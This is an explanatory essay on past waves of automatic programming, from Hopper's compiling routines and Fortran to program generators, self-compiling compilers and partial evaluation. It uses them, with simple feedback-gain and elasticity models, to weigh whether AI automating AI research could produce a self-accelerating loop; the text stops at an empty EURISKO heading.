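# What past waves of automatic programming suggest about AI systems that automate AI research

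## What is automatic programming, and when would it feed on itself?

Automatic programming means having a computer produce a program from a description at a higher level than the one programmers use at the time. Since the 1950s, people have repeatedly announced such tools, often predicting that the programming profession would soon end. A few also expected the tools to help build better versions of themselves, which would then help build even better ones, at an increasing pace.

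The expectation has returned because language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and code, now write most of the code at the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Some observers think this is the start of a loop in which AI builds better AI. Others see a more ordinary change, like the earlier move from machine code to modern programming languages. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports both views among experts at a July 2025 workshop.

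### A name that keeps moving upward

The earliest programmers wrote instructions in the machine's numerical code. An assembler is a program that lets programmers write short codes such as ADD instead, and translates these into numbers. A compiler lets them write a whole formula in a language such as Fortran, and translates it into machine instructions. In the 1950s people called both automatic programming. By 1992 nobody did, according to *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992), which describes the goal as a moving target. It also says that Fortran was arguably a greater step than anything since, because it let many more scientists use a computer without hiring a programmer. According to a University of Texas course page, *Automatic Programming*, "automatic" has meant "more automatic than current practice".

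Program generators came next. With a screen painter, an office worker draws a data-entry form, and the generator writes the code that controls the terminal and reads the database. This works well, but only for data-entry forms. Rich and Waters saw a general trade-off. People wanted a system that ordinary users could instruct, that worked in any field and that needed no human help, but every approach of the time gave up one of the three. Better compilers still required a programmer, each generator covered one narrow field, and programming assistants left much of the work to a person.

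Language models have eased that trade-off considerably because they accept plain English and will attempt almost any kind of program. Early in 2026 Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, began using the old term "automatic programming" for producing software with a language model under close human direction. He distinguishes this from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in general terms and takes whatever the model produces. He argues that the same model gives very different results depending on who directs it.

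### What AI research consists of

AI R&D is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Toner and colleagues divide it by the two main jobs at the leading AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, choose among ideas and puzzle over unexpected results. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, find bugs and collect data.

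Suppose a team suspects that a language model would learn faster if it trained on easy texts before hard ones. Scientists come up with this idea, choose it over twenty others, and decide how large a model would make a convincing test. Engineers then sort the texts, write the training code, keep the run going on several hundred chips, and perhaps find a bug that made the first result meaningless. The boundary between the two jobs is not sharp. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into ideas, experiment design, running and analysis, and counts writing and debugging code as part of design.

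A programming tool helps first with the engineer's tasks. It is unclear how much it helps with the rest of the work. Experiments also use research compute, the computing power a company devotes to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers, and writing code faster does not increase the supply of it.

### Replacing programmers, speeding programming, closing a loop

People often conflate three claims about these tools: that a tool replaces programmers, that it speeds up programming, and that it speeds up its own improvement.

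The prediction that automatic programming will replace programmers is the oldest and has the worst record. *On the persistent rumors of the programmer's imminent demise* (Mohammadi, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2023) traces it from Cobol and Fortran, through the logic programming of the 1980s, in which a programmer would state how outputs relate to inputs and the machine would find the steps, to the reusable components of the 1990s. Programmers were still needed after each of these. Rich and Waters give two reasons. First, cheaper programming leads people to attempt larger programs, which uses up the saving. Second, whoever writes the new, higher-level descriptions soon has to debug and maintain them, just as someone who keeps a complicated spreadsheet for years ends up maintaining something very much like a program.

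A tool can speed up programming a great deal without replacing anyone. Rich and Waters expected future systems to be more like vacuum cleaners, which leave a person with plenty to do, than like self-cleaning ovens.

A tool forms a feedback loop only if it speeds up its own improvement, whether or not it speeds up programming in general or replaces programmers. A generator that could write any payroll program in a minute might put every payroll programmer out of work, but it would not help build next year's generator, because a generator is not a payroll program. A text editor that saved its own developers one percent of their time would replace no one and hardly speed up programming, but it would form an extremely weak feedback loop.

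Weak feedback loops are common. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of better chips running better chip-design software, which in turn helps design better chips. They argue that AI may differ in how much of the work of building its next generation it could come to do. Showing that a loop exists therefore tells us little unless we also know how strong it is.

### Feedback gain

Say the makers of a programming tool improve it by 10 percent. They use the tool themselves, so they work a little faster, and in the next round the extra speed brings a further 5 percent that they would not otherwise have had. That 5 percent brings 2.5 percent, and so on. The feedback gain, *k*, is the further improvement that one unit of improvement brings about in the next round. Here *k* is 0.5. Treating small percentages as if they simply added, the whole series comes to

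1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

times the original improvement. With *k* at 0.5 that is 2, so the 10 percent grows to 20 percent and stops.

The same increase in *k* matters much more when *k* is close to 1. Raising *k* from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the total from 1.11 to 1.25, a barely noticeable difference, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 5 to 10. At exactly 1, every round brings as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, the formula no longer applies because each round brings more than the last. With *k* at 1.1, the first ten rounds together bring about 16 times the original improvement.

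*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number", which is the closest published counterpart to *k* and works rather like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the gain in research productivity from a better AI system, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives the company's testing, review and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose one step of capability raises research productivity by 30 percent, half of that gain gets through, and the next step is 20 percent harder. The result is 15/20, or 0.75, so the gains die out.

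Staff numbers and spending do not appear in that ratio. In the simplest version of the model, a company that doubles its research effort moves faster but keeps the same reproduction number, so rapid progress is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop's reproduction number can also pass 1 some time before anyone sees an acceleration. Burtsev adds that several laboratories, each below 1 alone, can be above 1 together if improvements spread among them.

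### The parts of the job that stay slow

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, is the commonest reason for a small *k*. Speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. If a part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Let coding take 40 percent of a research project. A tool that makes coding ten times faster makes the project 1.56 times faster. Instant coding would make it 1.67 times faster, and there the matter ends.

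Under this law, a loop that works only by speeding up coding weakens as coding gets faster. At the outset, making coding 10 percent faster makes the whole project nearly 4 percent faster. Once coding is already ten times faster, it takes up only about 6 percent of the remaining time, and a further 10 percent gain in coding speed makes the project only about half a percent faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a possible case in which people cannot review code as fast as the company's model Claude can write it, so human review becomes the bottleneck.

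Amdahl's arithmetic assumes a fixed list of tasks. Some of the slow tasks may be automated later, as people who expect an explosion predict. The list can also grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of contribution that AI systems cannot yet make. Research might then go very fast with people still central to it.

### Complements and substitutes

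Researchers can also change how they work when one input becomes plentiful, and how much this helps depends on whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. For example, ten bakers sharing one oven bake about as much bread as two bakers would. Inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other.

The most important inputs to AI research are thinking and research compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives arguments for and against the idea that more thinking can replace compute. Careful researchers can choose better experiments and learn from smaller ones, but they eventually have to test ideas at scale, which requires a lot of compute no matter how carefully they think.

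Their model uses a single number, the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when the inputs are complements and above 1 when they are substitutes. The table applies their formula to an invented laboratory that gives research compute and labour equal weight. It holds compute fixed and multiplies labour.

| Research labour | Effective research, complements (0.5) | Borderline (1) | Substitutes (2) |
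|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

If workers and the other inputs to research are complements, a workforce 100 times as large would not quite double research output, and no workforce could more than double it. Output has no such limit if the inputs are substitutes.

### The elasticity condition and its three regimes

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines these pieces into one condition. Its central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods let a company reach the same capability with half the training compute. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. The condition concerns the total elasticity of new algorithmic improvements (the amount a company adds to efficiency each year) with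 respect to the efficiency it already has.

Existing efficiency affects new improvements by two routes. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, whoever is looking. And higher efficiency gives more capable AI systems, which then help with the search. The strength of a route with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it, so the condition reads

(direct effect) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → new improvements) > 1.

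The threshold is a total elasticity of 1 because doubling the stock then doubles the yearly addition, which is just enough to keep the growth rate from falling. For example, a stock that grows by 50 percent a year must add half its size each year, so when the stock doubles, the addition must double too.

The invented cases below differ only in how much capability helps research. In all of them, the direct effect is 0.3, the elasticity of capability to efficiency is 0.8, growth starts at 50 percent a year, and staff and chips stay constant.

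| Capability → new improvements | Total elasticity | Growth rate after one doubling | After three doublings | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 41% | 27% | Fizzling |
| 0.875 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | Steady |
| 1.25 | 1.3 | 62% | 93% | Accelerating |

"Fizzling" is a slightly misleading word for the top row, because progress there never stops, and a company can keep up its growth rate by adding staff and chips every year. Older industries have done the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. The bottom row is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs.

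The total elasticity is closely related to *k* but not the same. Dividing the part that runs through AI capability by one minus the direct effect gives a loop gain, which crosses 1 when the total elasticity does. The loop gain is 0.57, 1 and 1.43 for the three rows. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the present loop below the threshold.

Capability can also accelerate without ever becoming infinite. In the usual equations, any exponent above 1 sends capability to infinity by a fixed date, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that slightly different equations give faster-than-exponential growth with no such date. He stresses how long each trip around the loop takes. Capability stays finite at every date unless that time shrinks towards zero. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month development cycle would limit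 a gain's growth to 20 percent every six months, regardless of staff size.

### Why full automation is not enough

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. These models do not support the step from full automation to such an explosion.

Even in a laboratory with no human researchers, growth in algorithmic efficiency can speed up or slow down, depending partly on how quickly the easier ideas run out. In the standard model, as Ord sets it out, AI labour is the number of chips times algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. Because workers duplicate effort, twice as many achieve less than twice as much, say 1.52 times as much. The doubling has also used up some of the easier ideas. If this alone would cut the growth rate to 0.57 of what it was, the combined effect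 is 1.52 × 0.57 = 0.87, so growth slows and keeps slowing. If it would cut the rate only to 0.76, the product is 1.15 and growth speeds up.

Limited research compute can also stop the loop. Whitfill and Wu assume an AI system that substitutes perfectly for human researchers. Even then, effective research hits a ceiling if labour and research compute are complements. An explosion would then require past discoveries to make later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers would have caused one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

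Full automation is not strictly necessary either. The elasticity condition does not require people to be absent, and Burtsev notes that a loop can transmit most of its gains with many humans in it, provided they check and adopt the AI systems' contributions efficiently.

A weakness of many such models is that they count AI workers but largely leave out how good the workers are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the usual assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure behind OpenAI's early GPT models. It therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its output per unit of computing power on those tasks. Ord considers a model of efficiency alone something of a lower bound, since the same AI workforce could also work on making AI systems more intelligent.

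The elasticities can also change over time. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Repeatedly halving the computing power that process uses cuts the total from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to about 56, but never below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are very likely, especially where results are easy to check. Some components also have little room to improve: a routine that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed. Someone who measured the loop during a spurt might well find a total elasticity above 1, which would be correct for that year but might not last.

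## What did earlier forecasters predict, and what happened?

People have predicted the end of programming about once a decade since the 1950s, and programmers still exist. Those failed predictions are weak evidence against the idea that AI will accelerate its own development, because most were about jobs or speed, and hardly any of the forecasters expected a programming tool to keep improving itself.

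### Compilers, 1952 to 1965

In May 1952 Grace Hopper, a mathematician who had helped to program the UNIVAC I, an early commercial computer, described a "compiling routine" in *The Education of a Computer*. A mathematician would list the operations a problem required, and the routine would fetch a subroutine for each from a library and join them into a program. Hopper (1952) wrote, "Stated bluntly, the compiling routine is the programmer". She predicted that with a well-stocked library, programming would take hours instead of weeks, and the human programmer could go back to being a mathematician.

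Hopper also came close to describing a loop. Any finished program could go into the library as a new subroutine, so each program people wrote would shorten the work on later ones. She expected higher levels of compiling routine too. Type A assembled programs, while type B worked out new formulas, such as the derivatives of a function, and passed them to type A. Hopper wrote that it could "scarcely be denied" that types C and D would follow. But people would still have to write every missing subroutine and design every new level, and she did not forecast that the pace would keep rising.

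IBM's *Preliminary Report* (1954) on Fortran, by John Backus and two colleagues, predicted that the language would cut the cost of solving an average problem by more than half, because it "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". In the report's breakdown, less than 25 cents of every dollar went on analysis and planning, more than 25 cents on the people who coded and debugged, about 25 cents on machine time for debugging, and the rest on running the finished program. Coding and debugging also took up more than three quarters of the elapsed time, so by the same reasoning answers would arrive in less than a quarter of the time. This is the arithmetic of Amdahl's law, by which faster coding can save at most the time or money that coding took.

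In 1957 the Fortran team recalled its original hope that the machine might "code problems for itself", according to the chronology *FORTRAN I*. These problems were scientific calculations and did not include writing a better compiler, so the phrase did not refer to self-improvement.

Cobol's designers had a different aim, agreeing in 1959 and 1960 that "more people should be able to program", according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), a history of such forecasts by a computer science teacher. The same history includes a much broader forecast, which covers programming only by implication. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

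### Programs without programmers, 1981 to 1987

In *Application development without programmers*, the consultant James Martin (1982, though often dated to 1981) promoted fourth-generation languages, in which users specify the report or data they want rather than the steps to produce it. In the preface, he made a more modest claim than the title suggests. He wrote that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of computers was growing so much faster than the number of programmers that most computers "will have to work at least in part without programmers" (quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025).

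Martin was therefore forecasting a shortage. EDP Analyzer's *Supporting End User Programming* (1981) likewise reports that data processing managers could not hire enough professionals, so they were tempted to let other staff write some of their own programs. Martin also wrote that a language deserved to be called fourth-generation only if its users got results in a tenth of the time that Cobol took. Clarke (1991), reviewing the successive generations of software, called this very optimistic because only very simple procedures ever showed gains of that size.

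In February 1981 the British magazine *Personal Computer World* introduced a program generator called The Last One. Its creator, David James, called it "the last human-produced program that needs to be written". The user chose steps from menus, such as reading a record or jumping to another step, and answered questions about anything missing. About six minutes later the generator had written a Basic program of 100 to 200 lines. In *The Last One*, Tebbutt (1981) suggested that it might become the last program "ever written by a human being", but also predicted a "massive expansion of the marketplace", because people would computerise things they would not previously have dreamt of. He expected this to create more jobs than the generator destroyed.

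The product's later history was less dramatic. *Micro program generators proliferate* (Library Systems Newsletter, 1982) reports that generators of this kind usually doubled productivity compared with Basic, after about a month of practice. *The last one* (Work Study, 1999) asked whether any readers remembered the product.

The story includes one small claim of a self-improvement loop. Before The Last One, James had spent years on an AI system, part of which could supposedly "learn and develop itself". It ran far too slowly to be useful, and according to Tebbutt (1981), in *Development of The Last One*, James got the system to generate the programs that solved the problem. That would be one round of self-improvement, but the claim comes from an enthusiastic magazine editor, and there is no sign that more rounds followed. When The Last One also ran too slowly in 1980, James took a week's holiday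 and thought of the solution himself.

On 4 September 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* ran the headline "programming, a profession with no future". The specialist it interviewed, Ezra Ben-Kochav, said that fourth-generation languages, AI languages and application generators required much less professional knowledge and halved a project's development time. He also cited American studies showing that fewer students were choosing computer science, which he took as a sign that demand for programmers was shrinking.

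### The few who predicted a loop

Engelbart (1962) argued that improvements in how people work with computers could help them make further improvements. Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, wanted to give people computers with screens on which they could arrange and revise their ideas. In his report, an imaginary user called Joe demonstrates such a system and explains that he can "turn right around and apply this" to improving his own methods. Similarly, Engelbart's research plan was for a laboratory to pursue the quickest gains first, then use its increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with tools for computer programmers. He thought most people pictured only a "one-pass improvement" and missed this "regenerative" effect.

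Engelbart gave no date, and no rate from which to calculate the feedback gain *k*. The closest he came was an estimate by his fictional character Joe that three people using the system together are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without it. Even if that number were real, it would measure only the one-time gain a team gets from the tools, not how much the team could then improve them.

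I. J. Good's loop needed no people once someone had built an "ultraintelligent" machine, one better than any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Good developed the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963, according to a note of his quoted in the blog post *Good 1964*. He published it as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought the machine's designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, but judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine "within the twentieth century".

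Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, modelled a feedback loop in a 1985 paper on the time scale of artificial intelligence. Once machines can do researchers' work, buying computers adds research labour. The added labour makes computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more labour. Under his assumptions, growth becomes infinite at a definite date, which he called the "infinity point".

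The table sorts the main forecasts by whether they concern replacement, speed or a loop.

| Forecast | Replaces programmers? | Speeds up programming? | Speeds up its own improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling routines, 1952 | Takes over their routine work | Hours instead of weeks | A growing library, but no forecast of acceleration |
| Fortran, 1954 | Takes over coding | Less than half the cost | No |
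| Engelbart's research tools, 1962 | No | Yes | Yes, with people in the loop |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1965 | Implied | Implied | Yes |
| The Last One, 1981 | Takes over coding | Minutes per program | Only in the story of James's earlier system |
| Martin's book, 1982 | In part, for lack of programmers | Tenfold | No |
| Solomonoff's equations, 1985 | Implied | Implied | Yes |
| *Maariv*, 1987 | Yes | Half the development time | No |

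The claim that people have repeatedly predicted compounding is mostly wrong, at least for these well-known cases. Three of the eight forecasts clearly involve a loop, and none of those three is about a compiler, generator or other programming tool that customers could buy at the time. The people who sold such tools promised speed, savings or freedom from programmers.

### What happened to the programmers

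Haldar writes in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* that the number of programmers grew dramatically after Fortran and Cobol, partly because companies could train ordinary employees to use Cobol in a few months. Haldar gives no figures. People were still complaining of a shortage in 1997, when Stanford News quoted two researchers who expected salaries for good software people to climb rapidly.

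The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes computer programmers, who write code to another person's design, from software developers, who also work out what the software should do. In 2000 each group had about 700,000 full-time employees, according to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*. By 2019 there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. Together the two groups had grown from 1.4 million to about 2.1 million, or slightly over 2 percent a year.

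The forecasters were right about programmers but wrong about the occupation as a whole. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 121,200 programmers in 2024, against about 1.7 million software developers. Some of the fall in programmer numbers may be due to officials reclassifying these occupations after 2019, but the numbers were already falling before then.

Newer languages also seem to have let each programmer produce more. Clarke reports a rule of thumb from the 1970s that people wrote about as many lines a day in a newer language as in an older one, so productivity depended on how much each line did. By Haldar's estimate, about 50 Fortran statements did the work of 1,000 assembly instructions. Together these would make coding some twenty times faster, although lines of code are a crude measure and leave out design and testing. Within the period of Fortran and Cobol, however, the studies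 Clarke cites found relatively little change in productivity. This fits poorly with the idea of a loop in which programming tools speed up their own improvement, because productivity should then have kept rising in the years between one kind of language and the next, and apparently it hardly did.

### Why cheaper software meant more programmers

When programs become cheaper to write, people order more of them. Whether this creates or destroys jobs depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose that a program's price is simply the cost of the programmer's time, and let *e* be the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one percent. If a tool makes programming *s* times faster, then

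new hours of work = old hours × *s*^(*e* − 1)

If programmers become ten times as productive and *e* is 0.5, employers need less than a third as many of them. If *e* is 1, employers need the same number, and if *e* is 1.5, they need more than three times as many.

Software has plausibly been above that line because new uses for it keep appearing. Martin and others had compared programmers with telephone operators, whom the telephone system had needed for only 50 to 80 years. Clarke answered that a telephone system always performs much the same simple function, whereas software performs many different functions and grows more complex as organisations link their systems together. The National Academies' *Computing Professionals* (1993) similarly predicted that computers would get easier to use but would also go into more products and services. According to Stanford News, a mobile phone in 1997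 already contained 300,000 lines of code. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* adds that as websites became more elaborate, the work split into "frontend" programming, for what the visitor sees, and "backend" programming, for the systems behind it.

Better tools don't account for all of this growth. Computers also became far cheaper over the same decades, which was the starting point of Martin's argument, and this would have raised the demand for programs even if compilers had not improved. Rising employment is consistent with a rebound from cheaper programming, but we can't infer the size of that rebound from it.

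The formula also depends on each program continuing to take some human time. Automatic telephone exchanges connected ordinary calls without an operator, so additional ordinary calls created no work for operators. Clarke's answer explains why demand for new software continued, but it doesn't establish whether people will still be needed to write it.

It is still unclear whether the rebound held in 2025 and 2026. The employment counts above end in 2024, before language models wrote most of the code at leading AI companies, and the Bureau's projection of 15 percent growth in developer jobs over a decade cannot settle the question either. It would be telling if the amount of software people commission rose rapidly while the number of developers fell. Student numbers are weaker evidence. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* reports that fewer students want to learn programming each year,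 but Ben-Kochav relied on the same sign in 1987, shortly before decades of growth.

### How much can such a record prove?

After eight apparent failures, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past record, would give the ninth forecast about a one in ten chance of coming true. That estimate is sound only if the eight are a fair sample of similar forecasts and all of them really failed.

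These forecasts are not a fair sample. People who write about failed forecasts look for failures, and they would find enough to fill a page whether forecasters were wrong 90% of the time or 50%. The entry *I. J. Good*, for example, comes from an anonymous website that collects AI forecasts and explains why each is "considered incorrect". Such collections also mix different kinds of claim. In the early 1990s the consultant Ed Yourdon predicted mass unemployment among American programmers. His forecast would fit in any such list, but he expected foreign competition, rather than automation, to cause the unemployment.

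A long run of failed predictions weakens the next one. If experienced people predict the end of programming every decade, another such prediction is little reason to think the end is either near or far off, since they would make it in either case. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* ends with the sensible advice to ask for better odds than "this time for sure", but those odds have to come from evidence about the tools.

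Some forecasts arguably came true but look like failures because the meaning of "programming" has changed. In 1954 "coding" meant writing out instructions for a particular machine. Very few programmers do that today, so IBM's forecast was right about coding, though wrong about debugging. People call it a failure because "coding" now means writing in languages like Fortran. Similarly, spreadsheets let office workers build calculations that once required a programmer, and *98% of Developers can’t program a computer* (2026) points out that using one no longer seems like programming at all.

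The forecasts also differ too much for the failure of one kind to count directly against another. Programmers kept their jobs largely because demand for software such as payroll systems and websites grew, and that growth has no bearing on *k*. A company might have hired more programmers every year whether its tools strongly improved one another or had stopped improving.

One explanation for the failures also applies to AI research. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* argues that each wave automated a chore and left people to decide what the program should do. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise consider working out a program's requirements one of the hardest problems in software engineering. If AI research also includes work that only people can do, Amdahl's law limits how much automating the rest can speed up the loop, just as it limited Fortran's savings. But this argument depends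 on what present systems can and cannot do, and the number of past failures adds little support.

Forecasts of compounding have barely been tested. Engelbart gave no date by which to judge his. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and none existed by then, but the explosion he predicted would start only after someone built one. Solomonoff's "infinity point" also presupposes machines that can do a researcher's work. Good was a capable statistician with a clear argument and was still too early by decades, so his miss is a reason for caution about dates. It leaves open whether the machine, once built, would do what he expected.

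## Why did compilers and EURISKO stop improving themselves?

Most people who forecast a self-improvement loop had no program to test the idea on, but a few programmers did, and ran it on itself. Compilers can translate their own source code, some programs can specialise themselves, and in the early 1980s a program called EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb. Each time, the gains soon ran out, though not always for the same reason.

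### How good was Fortran?

Backus (1981) recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that most automatic programming systems before Fortran made programs easier to write but five to ten times slower to run. Computers of the time used slow software routines for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with decimal points), which hid other inefficiencies. IBM's new 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, and would have exposed them. Backus's team feared that scientists would reject a compiler whose programs ran at half the speed of hand-written ones, so it put most of its effort into efficiency.

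*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. Fortran's developers chose this example, so it is weak evidence of the usual gain.

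Backus's 1958 paper *Automatic Programming* gives broader figures. Each statement produced seven instructions on average, far fewer than the twenty in Haldar's estimate. According to careful records kept by a contract programming firm, each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran. The programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. Coding and debugging usually made up half to three quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so by Amdahl's arithmetic the total would fall by 38 to 56 percent. IBM's 1954 forecast of "more than half" was therefore only a little optimistic.

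Backus also described something like a feedback loop. Researchers were using Fortran to write programs that played chess or proved geometry theorems, and some of them thought this would have been virtually impossible in machine code. He expected progress in "machine thinking" to improve automatic programming in turn. But people would still have to invent the new techniques, and he did not estimate how much each would help the other.

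### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is a program, so its developers can write it in the language it translates. Backus credits Corrado Böhm with the first description of such a compiler, in 1954. An optimising compiler makes the programs it translates faster, so one might hope that repeatedly compiling its own source code would produce a faster compiler each time.

Suppose that a team has an old compiler whose output is slow. The team writes the source code of a better one and translates it three times:

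- The old compiler translates the new source code into version 1. Version 1 can perform all the new optimisations, but it runs slowly because the old compiler produced it.
- Version 1 translates the same source code into version 2, which runs faster.
- Version 2 translates the same source code into version 3, which is identical to version 2.

Versions 1 and 2 follow the same source code, so they must turn the same input into the same output, and they differ only in speed. Compiler developers use this as a check. If versions 2 and 3 don't match, something has gone wrong.

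Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, described this dead end in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He also considered an exception, a compiler with so many possible optimisations to try that it always runs out of time. A faster version would try more of them and produce better output. If the compiler makes programs 20 percent faster in the time it has, then after compiling itself it gets 20 percent more done in the same time. If 20 percent more searching brings 20 percent more improvement, the next version is 20 × 1.2 = 24 percent faster than the original. The one after that is 20 × 1.24 = 24.8 percent faster, and the series approaches 25 percent. The feedback gain *k* is 0.2.

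The result depends heavily on the assumption of proportional returns, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) compared standard test programs with and without optimisation. One of them, the compiler gcc, ran 2.8 times as fast with optimisation. If improvement rose in proportion to searching, a compiler that made itself 2.8 times as fast would be about 6 times as fast as the original after the next round and 12 times as fast after the one following.

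Most real compilers work through a fixed list of optimisations and then stop, so a faster compiler finishes sooner but doesn't find more optimisations. The first pass can bring a large gain while *k* stays close to zero.

### How quickly do compilers improve?

Developers can add new optimisations by hand, and better compilers may help them a little with the next ones. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated the gains from this work, assuming that a compiler's optimisations made typical programs about four times faster and that researchers had been working on them for about 36 years. At that rate, program speed doubles every 18 years, which is about 4 percent a year. The estimate became known as Proebsting's law, a much slower counterpart to Moore's law for chips.

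Scott measured an average speed-up of 3.3 times for ordinary programs and 8.1 times for numerical ones. Over the 45 years from 1955, that is about 2.8 and 4.9 percent a year, while hardware improved by about 60 percent a year. The method probably understates compiler progress somewhat, because a modern compiler uses some techniques that the earliest ones lacked, even with its optimisations turned off.

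A blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), found even slower progress. It compares a 2010 and a 2020 version of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, on one graphics library. Code compiled with the newer version mostly ran 10 to 20 percent faster. At that rate, speed would double about every 50 years. The comparison was done in an evening and used carefully tuned code, which leaves a compiler less to improve.

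The newer version also took about twice as long to compile optimised code. Even if compiling LLVM with itself made it 15 percent faster, that would recover only a small part of the speed it had lost. If better compilers had been speeding up compiler research by much, the yearly gains should have grown over the decades. These rough measurements suggest that they shrank, if anything.

### Programs that specialise themselves

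Partial evaluation is a more ambitious kind of self-application. *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* (Jones, Gomard and Sestoft, 1993) explains it with a program that takes two inputs. If one input is already known, a partial evaluator can do the work that depends only on that input in advance, producing a specialised program that needs only the other. For example, if a program raises any number *x* to any power *n*, and *n* is always 3, the specialised program just computes *x* × *x* × *x*, without counting the multiplications.

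The method can also be applied to an interpreter, a program that runs another program on its data, one instruction at a time. Interpreters are slow because they work out what each instruction means every time they reach it. In 1971 Yoshihiko Futamura realised that specialising an interpreter to one program would amount to compiling that program, and that one could also specialise the partial evaluator. The table calls the partial evaluator *mix*. The first item in brackets is the program to specialise, and the second is its known input.

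| Futamura projection | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | mix(interpreter, program) | A compiled version of the program |
| Second | mix(mix, interpreter) | A compiler |
| Third | mix(mix, mix) | A compiler generator, which turns interpreters into compilers |

The three projections speed up different jobs. The first makes the program run faster, the second makes compiling faster, and the third makes producing compilers faster. Someone who runs the finished program a million times benefits only from the first. It is therefore hard to accept at face value the remark in *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) that if each projection brought a tenfold speed-up, the three together would bring a thousandfold one.

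There is also no useful fourth step. By construction, the compiler generator turns any program *p* into mix(mix, *p*). If we give it *mix*, it produces mix(mix, mix), which is the compiler generator, so it reproduces itself exactly, as the self-compiling compiler did.

Self-application did work in practice. In 1984 Neil Jones, Harald Søndergaard and Peter Sestoft at the University of Copenhagen built a partial evaluator called Mix to apply to itself and so generate compilers automatically (Sestoft 1985). But applying Similix, a leading later system, to itself often produced little speedup, and sometimes a slowdown.

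The possible gains also have a mathematical limit. *The Next 700 Program Transformers* (2021) cites a proof by Sørensen that partial evaluation and a stronger technique, positive supercompilation, can produce only linear speed-ups. A linear speed-up makes a program faster by at most some constant factor, however large its input. For example, a program that looks for duplicates among a million names by comparing every pair makes about 500 billion comparisons. Partial evaluation might make each comparison ten times faster, but it would not change the program to sort the names first, which would reduce the number of comparisons to roughly 20 million.

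*Lambda Calculi and Linear Speedups* (2002) proves a similar limit for the basic rewriting rules behind many functional programming languages. Some techniques, such as distillation, can speed up certain programs by more than a constant factor, but *The Long Way to Deforestation* (2024) judges distillation "generally impractical", largely because it takes so much computation. *Runtime Repeated Recursion Unfolding in CHR* (2023) describes such speed-ups as rare and mostly confined to parallel programs.

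A program could keep improving itself through constant-factor speedups if every round produced a new one. Although a second pass of partial evaluation made one compiled program another two times faster, the technique generally can't keep producing such gains, because little remains to specialise once it has used the inputs it knows in advance.

### EURISKO

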